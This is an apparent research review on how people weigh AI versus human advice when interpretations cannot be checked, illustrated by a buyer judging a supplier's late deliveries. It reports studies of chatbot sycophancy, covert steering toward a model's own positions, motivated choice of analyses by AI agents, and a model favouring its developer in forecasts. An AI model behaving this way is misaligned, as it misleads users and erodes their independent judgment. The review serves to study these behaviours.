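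The difference in weight also had little practical effect. Final answers missed by 26.6 points in the ChatGPT group and 27.3 in the other. The advice was no better than what people already thought, so giving one source almost twice as much weight as the other couldn't change accuracy much.

In 2025, Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 new students and added advice from university linguists. The students gave slightly more weight to the linguists' advice (0.55) than to ChatGPT's (0.51), and much less to advice from students in the earlier sessions (0.32). The linguists' reputation probably explains their slight lead over ChatGPT better than their performance does, since their estimates missed by about 31 points on average and ChatGPT's by 28. The linguists had no bonus to earn, however, so the comparison may underrate them. Fu and Hanaki suspect that ChatGPT's weight fell from 0.59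 in the earlier sessions because beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text had changed. This is only a guess, because the later sessions also used different students and moved a questionnaire.

In Liu and Sinchaisri's city-management forecasts, whether the AI or the human expert ranked higher depended on the calculation. These forecasts can't establish which source people trust more, because each source advised on only two of them and all participants saw the same forecasts in the same order. An apparent difference between sources might come from differences between the questions.

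When the study's participants saw advice from both the company's AI and a personal AI assistant, their final forecasts put a weight of 0.37 on the first and 0.28 on the second. They still put 0.35 on their own first forecast, even with two machines advising them. In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% of rounds with a ten-character code. Across the ten rounds that required a code, 20 of the 69 participants never obtained the advice and three obtained it every time.

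Some of those failures were typing errors, and the conditions always came in the same order, so the exact effect of a longer code is uncertain. Still, studies that show everyone the advice don't measure how often people would choose to ask for it. Two buyers who would give a chatbot's answer the same weight can rely on it to very different degrees, because one asks about every late delivery and the other almost never does.

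These comparisons suggest that people tend to give a machine's advice more weight than an anonymous peer's, and about as much as a recognized expert's. The machine's advantage shrinks or disappears when the alternative is people's own judgment. This pattern could easily change with the task. The studies are also weak evidence about how people weigh a trusted colleague's advice, because the human advisors in them were strangers, or only labels on a screen.

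### From estimates to interpretations

Most of the evidence concerns numbers. According to Fu and Hanaki, Castelo and colleagues (2019) found stronger aversion to algorithms on subjective tasks than on objective ones. If people regard the meaning of three missed deliveries as a matter of judgment, they might discount an AI's explanation of them more than its forecast of the next delay. But the Castelo result predates chatbots that can explain themselves fluently, and in the capability–personalization meta-analysis, a task's analytical or emotional character predicted little.

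Numerical tasks also make slight preferences easy to see. A student who trusts ChatGPT a little more than a classmate can move her estimate a few points further toward its advice. A buyer deciding whether to treat the foundry as broke or bluffing can also shift her confidence by a few points, but she may still have to pick one response. A slight preference for the AI might then change her decision or have no effect on it.

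The newest experiments come closer to testing interpretation, but neither required participants to work out what was going on. The Osaka students had to weigh ambiguous cues to judge where a text came from, but each article had a known correct percentage. The donation decision had no correct answer, but participants knew exactly what the situation was and were deciding how generous to be.

Professionals are just as scarce in these head-to-head experiments. The main exception is the national-security forecasters in Logg and colleagues' paper, and they too made numerical forecasts. The Osaka participants were students, Liu and Sinchaisri recruited theirs through a university course, and Maier and colleagues used an online panel. The linguists in Osaka only gave advice. If experience makes people less receptive to algorithms, as the forecasters' results suggest, studies of laypeople may overstate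 how readily a purchasing manager would follow an AI.

A more relevant experiment would give purchasing managers the same written explanation of a supplier's delays, telling half of them that it came from a chatbot and the other half that it came from a colleague they know. It would then record whether they ultimately acted on that explanation. None of the experiments above did this, so it is too early to say that employees defer to AI because they trust it more than their colleagues, or that professional skepticism will keep them from deferring.

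## What changes when there is no right answer to check against

A buyer can learn how far to trust a chatbot's delivery forecasts by checking them against arrival dates, but she may never get to check its explanations of why a supplier is late. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that feedback on real decisions may come late, depend on many things besides the advice, or never come. If a pump maker pays its foundry in advance and deliveries recover, the money may have solved a cash problem, or the foundry may have repaired a furnace that week.

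Jones and colleagues tested how much feedback matters. In one of their experiments, 203 students answered questions about science, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that students were, on average, 95% sure of. Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model persuaded 67% if it had been right in the first four and 21% if it had been wrong. Among students who got no feedback, it persuaded 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance.

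These students did resist some false claims. In the first four conversations, when the model disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. But without feedback, resisting earlier falsehoods did not make them warier of the model in the last conversation.

### Advice on facts and advice on opinions

Those questions all had right answers, even though the researchers withheld them from some students, but some judgments have no right answer. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of judgment by showing 177 Australian residents the same 24 faces twice. Participants estimated each person's age in one round and rated how trustworthy the person looked, from 0 to 100, in the other. After each answer, they saw the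 average answer from an earlier group as advice and could revise their own. The average weight of advice was 0.54 for age and 0.39 for trustworthiness.

This surprised the researchers. The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues had found that people give advice more weight on subjective questions, and Bailey also worked on the faces study. Both results could be true because the meta-analysis mostly compared different people doing different tasks. Its studies of subjective questions may also have differed from its other studies in who gave the advice or how much participants knew. For example, someone choosing a restaurant she has never visited needs other people's opinions, but she can judge a face by looking at it. Phillips and colleagues know of only two earlier experiments that asked the same people both kinds of question, and the results of the first agree with theirs. But Phillips and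 colleagues tested only one subjective judgment, how trustworthy a face looks, and it may be a special case.

Participants whose first estimates of age were further from the advice tended to give it more weight, while for trustworthiness there was a weak tendency to give more distant advice less weight. Phillips and colleagues suggest that people wanted accuracy when judging age and support for their own view when judging trustworthiness. A simpler possibility is that people saw little reason to change an opinion because of a number, especially as they agreed much less with one another in their first ratings of trustworthiness than in their estimates of age.

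The study does not test advice from AI, because the screen gave no source for the advice. It is also unclear which of the two tasks is closer to interpreting the late castings. Whether a furnace broke down is a fact, like a person's age, even if the buyer can't check it, but judging whether the foundry's sales director is dealing honestly with her is more like rating trustworthiness.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

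When people can't check whether an advisor is right, they can still tell whether it agrees with them. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments, with data from 360 people, on how this affects which advisor people choose. Participants judged which of two boxes held more dots, or estimated when historical events happened. They first worked with two computerized advisors in turn, then chose which one to hear from on each question.

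Without feedback, participants favored the advisor that had agreed with them more often, choosing it 61% of the time in the dots task and 63% in the dates task. With feedback on the dates, they chose it 52% of the time, which is no detectable preference, although the drop from 63% could be chance. Feedback had a clearer effect when participants chose between an accurate advisor and an agreeable one. Those who had received feedback chose the accurate advisor 83% of the time. Those who had not showed no overall preference, and individuals ranged from always choosing one to always choosing the other. So people without feedback tend to favor an advisor that agrees with them over one that disagrees, but they don't reliably favor it over a more accurate one.

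Relying on agreement is not foolish. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether the foundry is short of cash. Suppose the buyer is right with probability p, the advisor is right with probability a, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

Participants in the dots task were right 71% of the time. An advisor with 80% accuracy therefore agrees with them on 62.6% of questions (0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.20), and an advisor with 60% accuracy agrees on 54.2%. The more accurate advisor agrees more often, so agreement is some evidence of accuracy.

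How much agreement reveals about an advisor's accuracy depends on how often the buyer herself is right. If p is her accuracy and a is the advisor's, the formula can be rewritten as (1 − p) + (2p − 1)a. When p is 0.71, 10 extra points of advisor accuracy add 4.2 points of agreement. When p is 0.5, they add nothing. If she is wrong more often than right, a more accurate advisor agrees with her less often. This may explain part of what Jones and colleagues found. They chose the questions for the first four conversations so that each student had been right on exactly half, which meant the model agreed with the student on half whether it was reliable or not. Students couldn't use agreement to judge the model's reliability, which probably made the always-wrong model harder to detect than it would be in ordinary use.

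Even at 71%, telling the advisors apart takes many cases. Over the 60 questions that participants answered with each advisor, the worse one would agree with the buyer more often by chance about one time in six. She would need roughly 270 cases with each of two chatbots to be fairly sure which agreed with her more. Having more possible readings helps somewhat, because a buyer and an advisor who are both wrong may choose different wrong readings. With three readings, and errors split evenly between the two wrong ones, the same advisors would agree with her 59.7% and 48.4% of the time.

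It also makes sense to give agreement more weight on questions where one has good grounds for one's own answer, since p is higher there. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) found that a model that scales agreement by the person's confidence could distinguish accurate from merely agreeable advice without feedback. Their participants only partly did so. Without feedback, the trust they reported in an advisor followed how much it agreed with them and not its accuracy, while changes in their confidence reflected both.

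### When agreement misleads

The formula assumes that the advisor forms its own view. Current chatbots often don't, because they are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user's stated or implied view. Suppose a chatbot would be right 80% of the time by itself, but on half of all questions it repeats what the buyer already thinks. If she is right 71% of the time, the chatbot's accuracy falls to 75.5%, but its agreement with her rises from 62.6% to 81.3%, so it looks better to her if she judges it by agreement.

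Shared errors have the same effect without any flattery. A chatbot that has read the same emails as the buyer and makes mistakes on exactly the same cases will agree with her every time and be right 71% of the time. An equally accurate advisor whose errors were independent of hers would agree with her on only 59% of questions.

If a buyer is right 71% of the time, an advisor that is never wrong will agree with her on only 71% of questions. A chatbot that agrees with her more often than that must be sharing some of her mistakes, so agreement above 71% could serve as a warning. But she would need feedback to know that her accuracy is 71%, and if she thinks it is 95%, near-constant agreement will seem normal.

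Someone who reasons correctly from what a chatbot provides can also be misled. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that if an AI picks examples to fit a user's hypothesis, and she takes them for a fair sample, she grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. They then asked 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each later round, an AI supplied another set of numbers that fit the rule. When these sets came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% when GPT-5.1 chose them in its usual way. A buyer who tells a chatbot she suspects a cash problem, and asks for signs of one, may likewise be getting evidence picked to fit her suspicion.

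Checking the AI's answers against other sources would help, but people may choose the wrong answers to check. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a company that wants its AI to look as reliable in the user's field as in the fields it advertises. If the user checks all answers equally often, the company does best when the AI exaggerates, because bold answers resemble those of a well-informed system. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, the company does best by shifting some answers toward what she already believes, because she is less likely to check those. The paper does not show that any company reasons this way, but the user's habit is easy to recognize in a buyer who checks a credit report only when the chatbot contradicts her.

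Users who know about sycophancy can correct for it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) presents a theoretical model of two people with opposite leanings who receive AI advice. If they expect the right amount of flattery, they discount it correctly on average, and the advice brings their choices closer together. Their choices converge less if they underestimate it. But it is hard to learn how much flattery to expect without feedback.

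### Updating on a recommendation with no explanation

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to an AI whose workings they don't know (the "DGP", or data-generating process, is whatever produces the AI's recommendation). In each of 160 rounds, 377 US residents saw a face and gave the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then told them whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and they could revise their answer. They never learned the person's true age between rounds.

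Participants did not change their estimates in 78.6% of cases. When the AI confirmed a view that was already strong, the average change was under one percentage point. Contradiction had far more effect. People who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less moved from 2.5% to 31.8% on average after the AI answered "over 21". When the AI contradicted a less extreme view, the average shift was about 8 points. Similarly, people estimating ages in the faces study gave more weight to advice that was further from their own answer.

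Kovach and colleagues told half the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and how often it was right about people over and under 21. This barely changed how participants revised their estimates after seeing its advice. Afterwards, the informed group put the AI's accuracy at 68% on average and the uninformed group at 67%. Both groups gave the AI's advice too little weight. If any probability above 50% counts as an answer of "over 21", participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it. Copying the AI would have made them right 76.3% of the time.

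The students who talked with GPT-4.5 had the opposite problem, since they followed a model that had always been wrong. The form of the advice may partly explain this. Jones and colleagues also gave some students a single line naming the answer, with no argument. On the last question, this persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. People may therefore trust a chatbot that explains why the foundry is late more than a risk score with the same record, whether or not the explanation is sound.

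Both experiments required an answer, but when a situation is ambiguous, the most accurate response may be that nobody knows yet. AI advice seems to make people less willing to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 876 people in which showing AI advice cut the share of questions on which they suspended judgment by about 33 percentage points. Raising the stakes did not detectably change that drop. Participants' accuracy also fell, by about 20 points without stakes and 13 with them.

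### What a reported accuracy figure measures

An organization that can't check an AI's interpretations case by case might look for a published accuracy score. The 76% in the age experiment was sound because the researchers knew how old each person was. In many professional fields, the score measures how closely the AI's answers match other people's judgments.

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) is based on 11 months of fieldwork in the radiology department of a large US hospital, where managers (most of them practicing radiologists) were evaluating five AI tools. The developers reported high scores on a measure called AUC, which is the probability that a tool ranks a random case of disease above a random healthy case. A perfect tool scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. One tool, which estimates the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray, scored 0.989.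 But when the managers tried the tools on the hospital's own cases, all five disappointed them.

To find the reason, the managers examined the "ground truth", the answers that developers treat as correct when they train and test a tool. For the bone age tool, this was the average opinion of three pediatric radiologists. For a tool that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, it was the diagnoses of four radiologists. The answers for two breast cancer tools were firmer, since they came from biopsies for one and from biopsies or a one-year follow-up for the other. But the managers found that the experts who had read images for the mammogram tool had not looked at the patients' earlier scans, which radiologists consider essential in practice.

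The hospital's own tests had the same weakness. Managers compared the bone age tool's results with the average of two of their radiologists' estimates, and the breast ultrasound tool's results, in most cases, with one radiologist's opinion. A poor result could mean the tool was wrong, or that the hospital's experts had learned different standards from the developer's. One manager said of this standard, "is the radiologist right? We don't know!" The managers went ahead with three of the tools anyway, including one for outlining brain tumors, partly because they had a low opinion of their existing method.

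An accuracy score of this kind measures how often the tool agrees with experts, rather than with the buyer. Suppose a tool matches expert labels on 90% of yes-or-no cases, and the experts themselves are right on 85%. The tool is right on 75% of cases if every mismatch is its own error, and on 95% if every mismatch is the experts' error. The score is 90% in both cases, and a tool that has learned the experts' habitual mistakes will score higher by repeating them.

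This evidence comes from one hospital, whose tools were image classifiers from 2019, but the same problem arises in any field where people supply the labels. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the example of hiring software that learns from past applicants, each labeled "good candidate" or not. A vendor selling the pump maker a tool to explain late deliveries would also face this problem. Court records show which suppliers went bankrupt, but an analyst would usually have to judge which ones were only bargaining, and the tool would learn from that judgment.

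## How language models read ambiguous situations

A buyer who pastes the foundry's emails into a chatbot and asks why three deliveries were late gets back a page of prose. Before she reacts to it, the page has already narrowed the question in four ways:

- **Facts.** The emails may contain forty details, of which the answer mentions five. If it includes the sales director's silence but not a note about a furnace inspection, she reads a case for a cash problem.
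- **Category.** Calling the situation "supplier distress" brings credit checks to mind, while calling it "a negotiating tactic" brings up contracts and penalties.
- **Options.** A list of advance payment, a second source and a penalty notice leaves out visiting the foundry, or waiting a month.
- **Certainty.** "They are probably short of cash" and "the emails don't show why" could both be answers to the same emails.

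A colleague's account would narrow the question in the same ways. Several studies from 2026 measure how language models narrow it and what changes their answers.

### How open questions get closed

In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short descriptions of puzzling behavior by a date, a teacher, a boss or a friend. In one, a supervisor has been unusually cold in two meetings, but nothing explicit has happened. Each description fit several explanations, and nobody could check the other person's intentions. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each replied to all 24, and only nine of the 72 replies left the question open. To count as open, a reply had to admit the uncertainty, avoid settling on one explanation and give no advice that assumed one.

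Only 29 replies committed to a single account of what had happened, but 63 recommended an action that assumed one. All 18 replies about workplaces gave such advice, although only four committed to one account. A chatbot could similarly tell the buyer that several explanations are possible and then advise her to line up a second foundry, which mainly makes sense if the first one is failing. Hedging was often superficial too, with 63 replies using words like "maybe" while building toward one favored explanation.

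This was a small study of models from March 2025. One author coded all the replies, and the instructions told the models they were helping someone interpret the situation, which invites an interpretation. The counts are also slightly inconsistent. Claude's replies hedged misleadingly in 22 of 24 cases, GPT's gave premature advice in 23 and Gemini's in all 24, so at most three replies can have avoided both faults, and the figure of nine may be too high.

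### Identical data, different conclusions

An AI agent, a model that can run code and work through a task in many steps, has more freedom to select facts than a chatbot answering a single question. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested four agents on the same data under different labels, in 1,800 runs covering medicine, elections and military forecasts. In the medical task, agents judged from 20,000 synthetic health records whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The exposure was labeled alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X". Beforehand, all four agents had rated alcohol the most likely cause of the three and vaccination the least likely.

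The exposure in these records was harmful. Three of the four agents consistently concluded this about alcohol but not about vaccination. An analysis that adjusted for patients' earlier health revealed the harm, while one that also adjusted for clinic visits and medication after the exposure made it look smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred an analysis that adjusted for the later measures in 66% of vaccination runs and 6% of alcohol runs.

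Yang built a second dataset to test whether the agents just thought that alcohol and vaccines call for different methods. In this dataset, the exposure was harmless and the extra adjustment created a false sign of harm. Two agents preferred the flawed analysis in 12% and 20% of alcohol runs but in no vaccination runs, which suggests that they chose methods partly by whether the result matched their expectations. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided the flawed analysis in this version, and GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred it in either version. The patterns were weaker in the election and military tasks.

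It can be reasonable to use prior expectations when interpreting evidence. Suppose the foundry would be three times as likely to send these emails if it were short of cash than if it weren't. An analyst who had put the chance of a cash problem at 25% should raise it to 50%, and one who had put it at 50% should raise it to 75%. Both have read the emails correctly. But a buyer who asks an agent what the delivery records show will probably treat its answer as evidence from the records alone, and she can't correct for an expectation she doesn't know about. Clearer instructions help somewhat. When Yang specified which effect to estimate and which measures came after the exposure, the gap between one agent's conclusions on alcohol and vaccination fell from 88 percentage points to 54.

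### Describing the same odds as gains or losses

Wording can also change how certain the advice sounds. A 60% chance that the castings will arrive in time is a 40% chance that they won't. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applied this equivalence to 240 scenarios about health, finance, careers and legal claims, each at four levels of probability. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain to a proposed action, such as making an investment.

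When the prompt gave the chance of failure instead of the chance of success, the recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Only 0.63% of cases flipped between "yes" and "no", so an evaluator who looked only for reversed advice would miss almost all of the changes. The other changes were to or from "uncertain". In the most common one, the model answered "uncertain" when given the chance of success and "no" when given the chance of failure.

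Random variation explains little of the effect. In a follow-up with three models, answers to the same wording differed about 7% of the time, compared with 34% across the two wordings. Stating both probabilities in the prompt cut the share of answers that changed with the wording to 6.7%, while telling the models to look past the wording cut it only to 22.8%. Consistent advice can still be bad, however. The buyer also faces a harder problem than these scenarios, because nobody has given her the odds that the foundry is short of cash.

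### Which options models favor

The options a model offers may reflect fashion more than the facts of the case. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and other models on seven common tensions in business. Whatever the company's circumstances, the models mostly favored differentiation over commoditization, using AI to assist workers over automating their jobs, and long-term over short-term strategies. Levina (2026) reports that the pattern held across thousands of simulations. The researchers compared such a model to a new MBA graduate or junior consultant (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

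A chatbot that favors long-term strategies might steer the buyer toward repairing her relationship with the foundry, even if the foundry is bluffing. But models don't all favor the same things. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility and Green Supply Chains* (2025) found that Claude's answers strongly rejected the idea that shareholders come first, while LLaMA's and DeepSeek's were more accepting of it. The five models' answers also shifted when the prompt told them to answer as an employee of a company with a particular culture.

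### Returning the user's own view

A chatbot can be sycophantic without saying anything false, through its choice of which considerations to raise. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports an experiment in which 1,500 people faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They stated which way they were leaning and, in most rounds, then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the person's leaning, and 62% of the considerations it raised were supportive. The researchers also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models, and every model raised more supporting points than opposing ones. They found no trend toward more or less sycophancy since 2024.

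A model may also judge someone more harshly when it is not addressing them. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models judged each case independently and also replied to the person who posted it. Models that judged someone to be in the wrong often left that out of the reply. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that 36% of replies to first-person accounts built up the narrator's own interpretation, compared with 19% of replies to third-person accounts.

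### Substituting the model's view

Models can also steer people away from their own views. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 questions with no correct answer to six models, on topics including public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette and software choices. They first made each model pick a side, and treated that pick as the model's position. In fresh conversations, a user mentioned the question, leaned toward one side and asked for help thinking it through. Two other AI models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favored the side the advising model had picked.

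Let a be the score when the user leans toward the model's side and b the score when the user leans against it. The two influences are:

model's influence = (a + b)/2

user's influence = (a − b)/2

A model that always backs the user at full strength scores +4 when the user agrees with it and −4 when the user disagrees, so its own influence is 0 and the user's is 4. A model that always backs its own side at full strength scores +4 both times, so its own influence is 4 and the user's is 0. In one pair of replies, Claude Sonnet 5 advised on whether a small team should keep its code in one repository or several. It favored one repository, scoring 2.0 with a user who agreed and 2.5 with a user who didn't. Its own influence was therefore 2.25 and the user's was −0.25, because it argued for one repository slightly more strongly when the user disagreed.

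The averages on public policy differ widely between models:

| Model | Model's influence | User's influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

All six models could argue either side at nearly full strength when asked, so ability does not explain these differences. Pradhan and colleagues attribute them to training.

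Users seldom learn that a model has a position. Models criticized the user's view one-sidedly in 46% of replies when they had picked the other side, and in 16% when they had picked the same side. In 85% of all these critical replies, the model never presented a view as its own. Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering, which seems too strong for some cases. Grok, for example, opened its replies on canceling student debt with "No" whichever way the user leaned, so the disagreement was plain. But the user didn't learn that this was one position on a question with no correct answer.

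A model's preferences can also affect its factual estimates. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 put the chance of the AI bubble bursting lower when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was considering one in OpenAI. Coding agents also gave higher grades to texts labeled as the work of a more capable model, even though the same model had written them all. A model could likewise rate a supplier more highly if a buyer's files identify it as a market leader, but nobody has tested that.

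Sycophancy would deepen disagreements within an organization, while steering would produce agreement. Suppose purchasing suspects that the foundry is going bankrupt, finance suspects that the foundry is using a bargaining tactic, and both ask the same chatbot. A sycophantic model gives each department better arguments for what it already believed. A model that steers gives both the same reading, and they may treat their new agreement as confirmation even though it came from a single source.

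### When each pull is stronger

Which influence is stronger depends mainly on the model, as the table shows, but also on the subject. The models' push toward their own side was strongest on moral questions and weakest on public policy. The user's influence was about half a point lower when the user was making their own decision than when they were only discussing a question.

Models tend to agree more with users who argue their case than with users who ask for an opinion. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had an AI play users who discussed 38 contested topics with 13 models in Portuguese. They called a model sycophantic on a topic if, after five turns, it sided both with a user who supported the claim and with one who opposed it. The median model was sycophantic on 50% of topics when users asked for its opinion and on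 79% when they only argued their case. This isn't inevitable, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was sycophantic on only 8% of topics when users argued. Grok 4.2 was sycophantic on 63%, even though Grok 4.6 appears independent in the table. The newer version may behave differently, or it may also give way after five rounds of argument.

Users have more influence over a model's answer when the model is uncertain. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions many times, then suggested a wrong answer. On business questions, the models switched to the wrong answer 16% of the time on average when their earlier answers had all been the same, and 30% when they had varied. These were exam questions with correct answers, but if interpretive judgments work similarly, the buyer's suspicion should influence the model most when she asks why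 this foundry is late, because the model knows little about it. The model's own view might matter more when she asks whether she owes a struggling supplier early payment, which is a moral question.

### From slanted answers to decisions

Much of this evidence consists of one AI scoring another's text, and most of the questions already stated two sides. None of the studies measured how often a model fails to mention a plausible explanation, such as the foundry having found a better-paying customer.

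Slanted answers don't necessarily produce slanted decisions either. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* is the only one of these studies that measured what people then chose. Talking to the sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the experts surveyed had expected it to drive them apart. One likely reason is that 38% of the considerations it raised still went against the user. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, almost all the convergence disappeared. But these conversations lasted about three minutes, and the effect could be quite different for a buyer who has spent weeks discussing one supplier with the same chatbot.

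## When decision makers adopt the AI's reading

Whether people adopt an AI's reading may depend as much on whether their own explanation still seems to work as on what the AI writes. Suppose the pump company's buyer has been sure for a month that the foundry is bluffing, and a chatbot suggests that the foundry has found a customer who pays better. According to sensemaking theory, her frame (the mental structure that tells her which facts matter) leads her to overlook facts that don't fit. As long as the bluffing theory seems to work, she will probably bend the suggestion to fit it or dismiss it as a software error. Then the foundry pays the late-delivery penalty without objecting, which is odd for a supplier seeking a better price. Her frame has unexpectedly failed and she has no other, so she looks for help from colleagues, the foundry's other customers or the chatbot. The first plausible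 account she gets relieves her confusion, and she uses it to interpret later facts.

People in this state may follow cues they would normally ignore. In 2009, the pilots of Air France flight 447 followed faulty steering cues from their flight director displays, although they were trained to disregard these displays when airspeed readings were unreliable. Di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) cite this case in *Sensemaking and AI* and report three experiments on whether a failed frame also makes people more likely to follow an AI.

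### Breaking a frame on purpose

In the first experiment, 193 employed graduates solved four number puzzles online. The first two had easy solutions in which the numbers kept rising, so participants learned to expect a rising sequence. The third was ambiguous enough that the researchers could credibly tell some participants their answer was right and others that it was wrong. This feedback was the manipulation, and being told "wrong" represented the failure of a frame.

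The fourth puzzle was 4, 12, blank, 28, blank. Adding 8 each time gives 20 and 36. Some participants could click to see a suggestion from an AI that had supposedly been right 70% of the time in earlier tests. It suggested 40 and 36, which breaks the rising pattern but fits another rule, since 4 + 36 and 12 + 28 both equal the middle number, 40. Nobody in the control group came up with this answer unaided. Participants expected to lose half their bonus if they gave a correct answer but couldn't explain it.

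The odds ratios that di Prisco and Dello Russo report imply the following counts for the 93 people who saw the suggestion:

| Response to the AI's suggestion | Last answer "right" (41 people) | Last answer "wrong" (52 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected it without much thought | 22 (54%) | 9 (17%) |
| Tried to explain it, then rejected it | 12 (29%) | 23 (44%) |
| Accepted it but couldn't explain it | 6 (15%) | 18 (35%) |
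| Accepted it and could explain it | 1 (2%) | 2 (4%) |

Negative feedback roughly tripled the odds of accepting the suggestion, raising the acceptance rate from 17% to 38%, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.1 to 8.1). Feedback had a larger effect on quick dismissal, as people told their last answer was right had about 5.5 times the odds of rejecting the suggestion without much thought. So being told they were wrong mainly made people take the AI's suggestion seriously, and most still rejected it. Of the 27 who accepted it, only three could explain why it was right.

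Another 39 people, about 30% of those who had the option to see the suggestion, never clicked, and the researchers left them out. The feedback came before the choice to click, so it may also have affected who looked, and the people in the two columns may differ slightly.

### Explaining the AI's answer and forgetting the problem

To examine what people were thinking, the second experiment had fifty management students think aloud while solving the same puzzles over a video call. This time, everyone saw the AI's suggestion. Those whose frame had failed spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain it, compared with 41 seconds for the others. No other phase of their problem-solving differed significantly between the groups.

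Eleven students accepted the suggestion. Seven of them spent all their remaining time trying to justify it and never returned to the original problem. Di Prisco and Dello Russo call this "problematization pivoting". One student recalled becoming "obsessed with finding the pattern by looking at the solution". Five of the seven found no explanation but accepted the answer anyway, and the other two found one and looked no further.

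A buyer could make the same switch without noticing. She begins by asking why the castings are late, and after reading the chatbot's answer she asks what would show that the foundry has a better-paying customer. She will probably find some evidence, because the sales director's silence fits that explanation as well as it fits the others. Her search may take all afternoon and look like careful checking, but it tests only one explanation.

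The researchers classify people who accept an answer they can't explain as "unengaged" and call their acceptance blind. In this experiment, the label fits only one of the six students in that category, because the other five tried to make sense of the suggestion and failed. Time spent reviewing an AI's answer is therefore a poor sign that someone has judged it independently.

Trying to understand the AI's suggestion often led students to reject it, however. Of the 25 students whose frame had failed, 17 tried to explain the suggestion and then turned it down. Some found a different solution while trying to understand the AI's. Seven students accepted the suggestion after negative feedback and four after positive feedback, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that a failed frame redirects attention than that it changes decisions.

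### When the suggestion is wrong

The suggestion of 40 and 36 was unusual but valid, so accepting it was not a mistake. In the third experiment, di Prisco and Dello Russo told all 163 participants that their third answer was wrong, then gave them one of three suggestions or none. They counted any answer that fit a possible pattern as correct. Without a suggestion, 90% of participants answered correctly. So did 90% of those given 16 and 44, a valid suggestion that kept rising, and all of those given 40 and 36. Only 65% answered correctly when given 48 and 36, which the researchers had designed to fit no pattern.

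Accepting the wrong suggestion counted as an error, so anyone who accepted it was certain to add to this drop. The reported ratios imply that 12 of the 40 people who saw the suggestion accepted it, and that 26 of the other 28 answered correctly, which is about as good as the group without AI. Almost all of the drop therefore came from the people who accepted the suggestion.

Those people seem to have been poor at telling a bad answer from an unfamiliar one. About 30% accepted the meaningless suggestion and 23% accepted the valid one that broke the pattern, a difference that could again be due to chance. More of them, 48%, accepted the rising suggestion, and most who did could explain it. Everyone in this experiment had experienced a failure, so it can't show whether failure makes wrong advice more harmful.

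### From puzzles to suppliers

The "AI" in these experiments was a line of text written by the researchers, and it gave no reasons. A chatbot that explains why the foundry is late gives the buyer a justification, whereas the puzzle solvers had to invent their own. In the persuasion experiment by Jones and colleagues, a conversation with a model changed far more minds than a bare answer did. Adoption may therefore be more common with chatbots than it was in the puzzle experiments. Di Prisco and Dello Russo also expect more adoption in real organizations, because people can reconcile a surprising suggestion with ambiguous facts more easily than with arithmetic. Both arguments are plausible, but the puzzle experiments don't test them.

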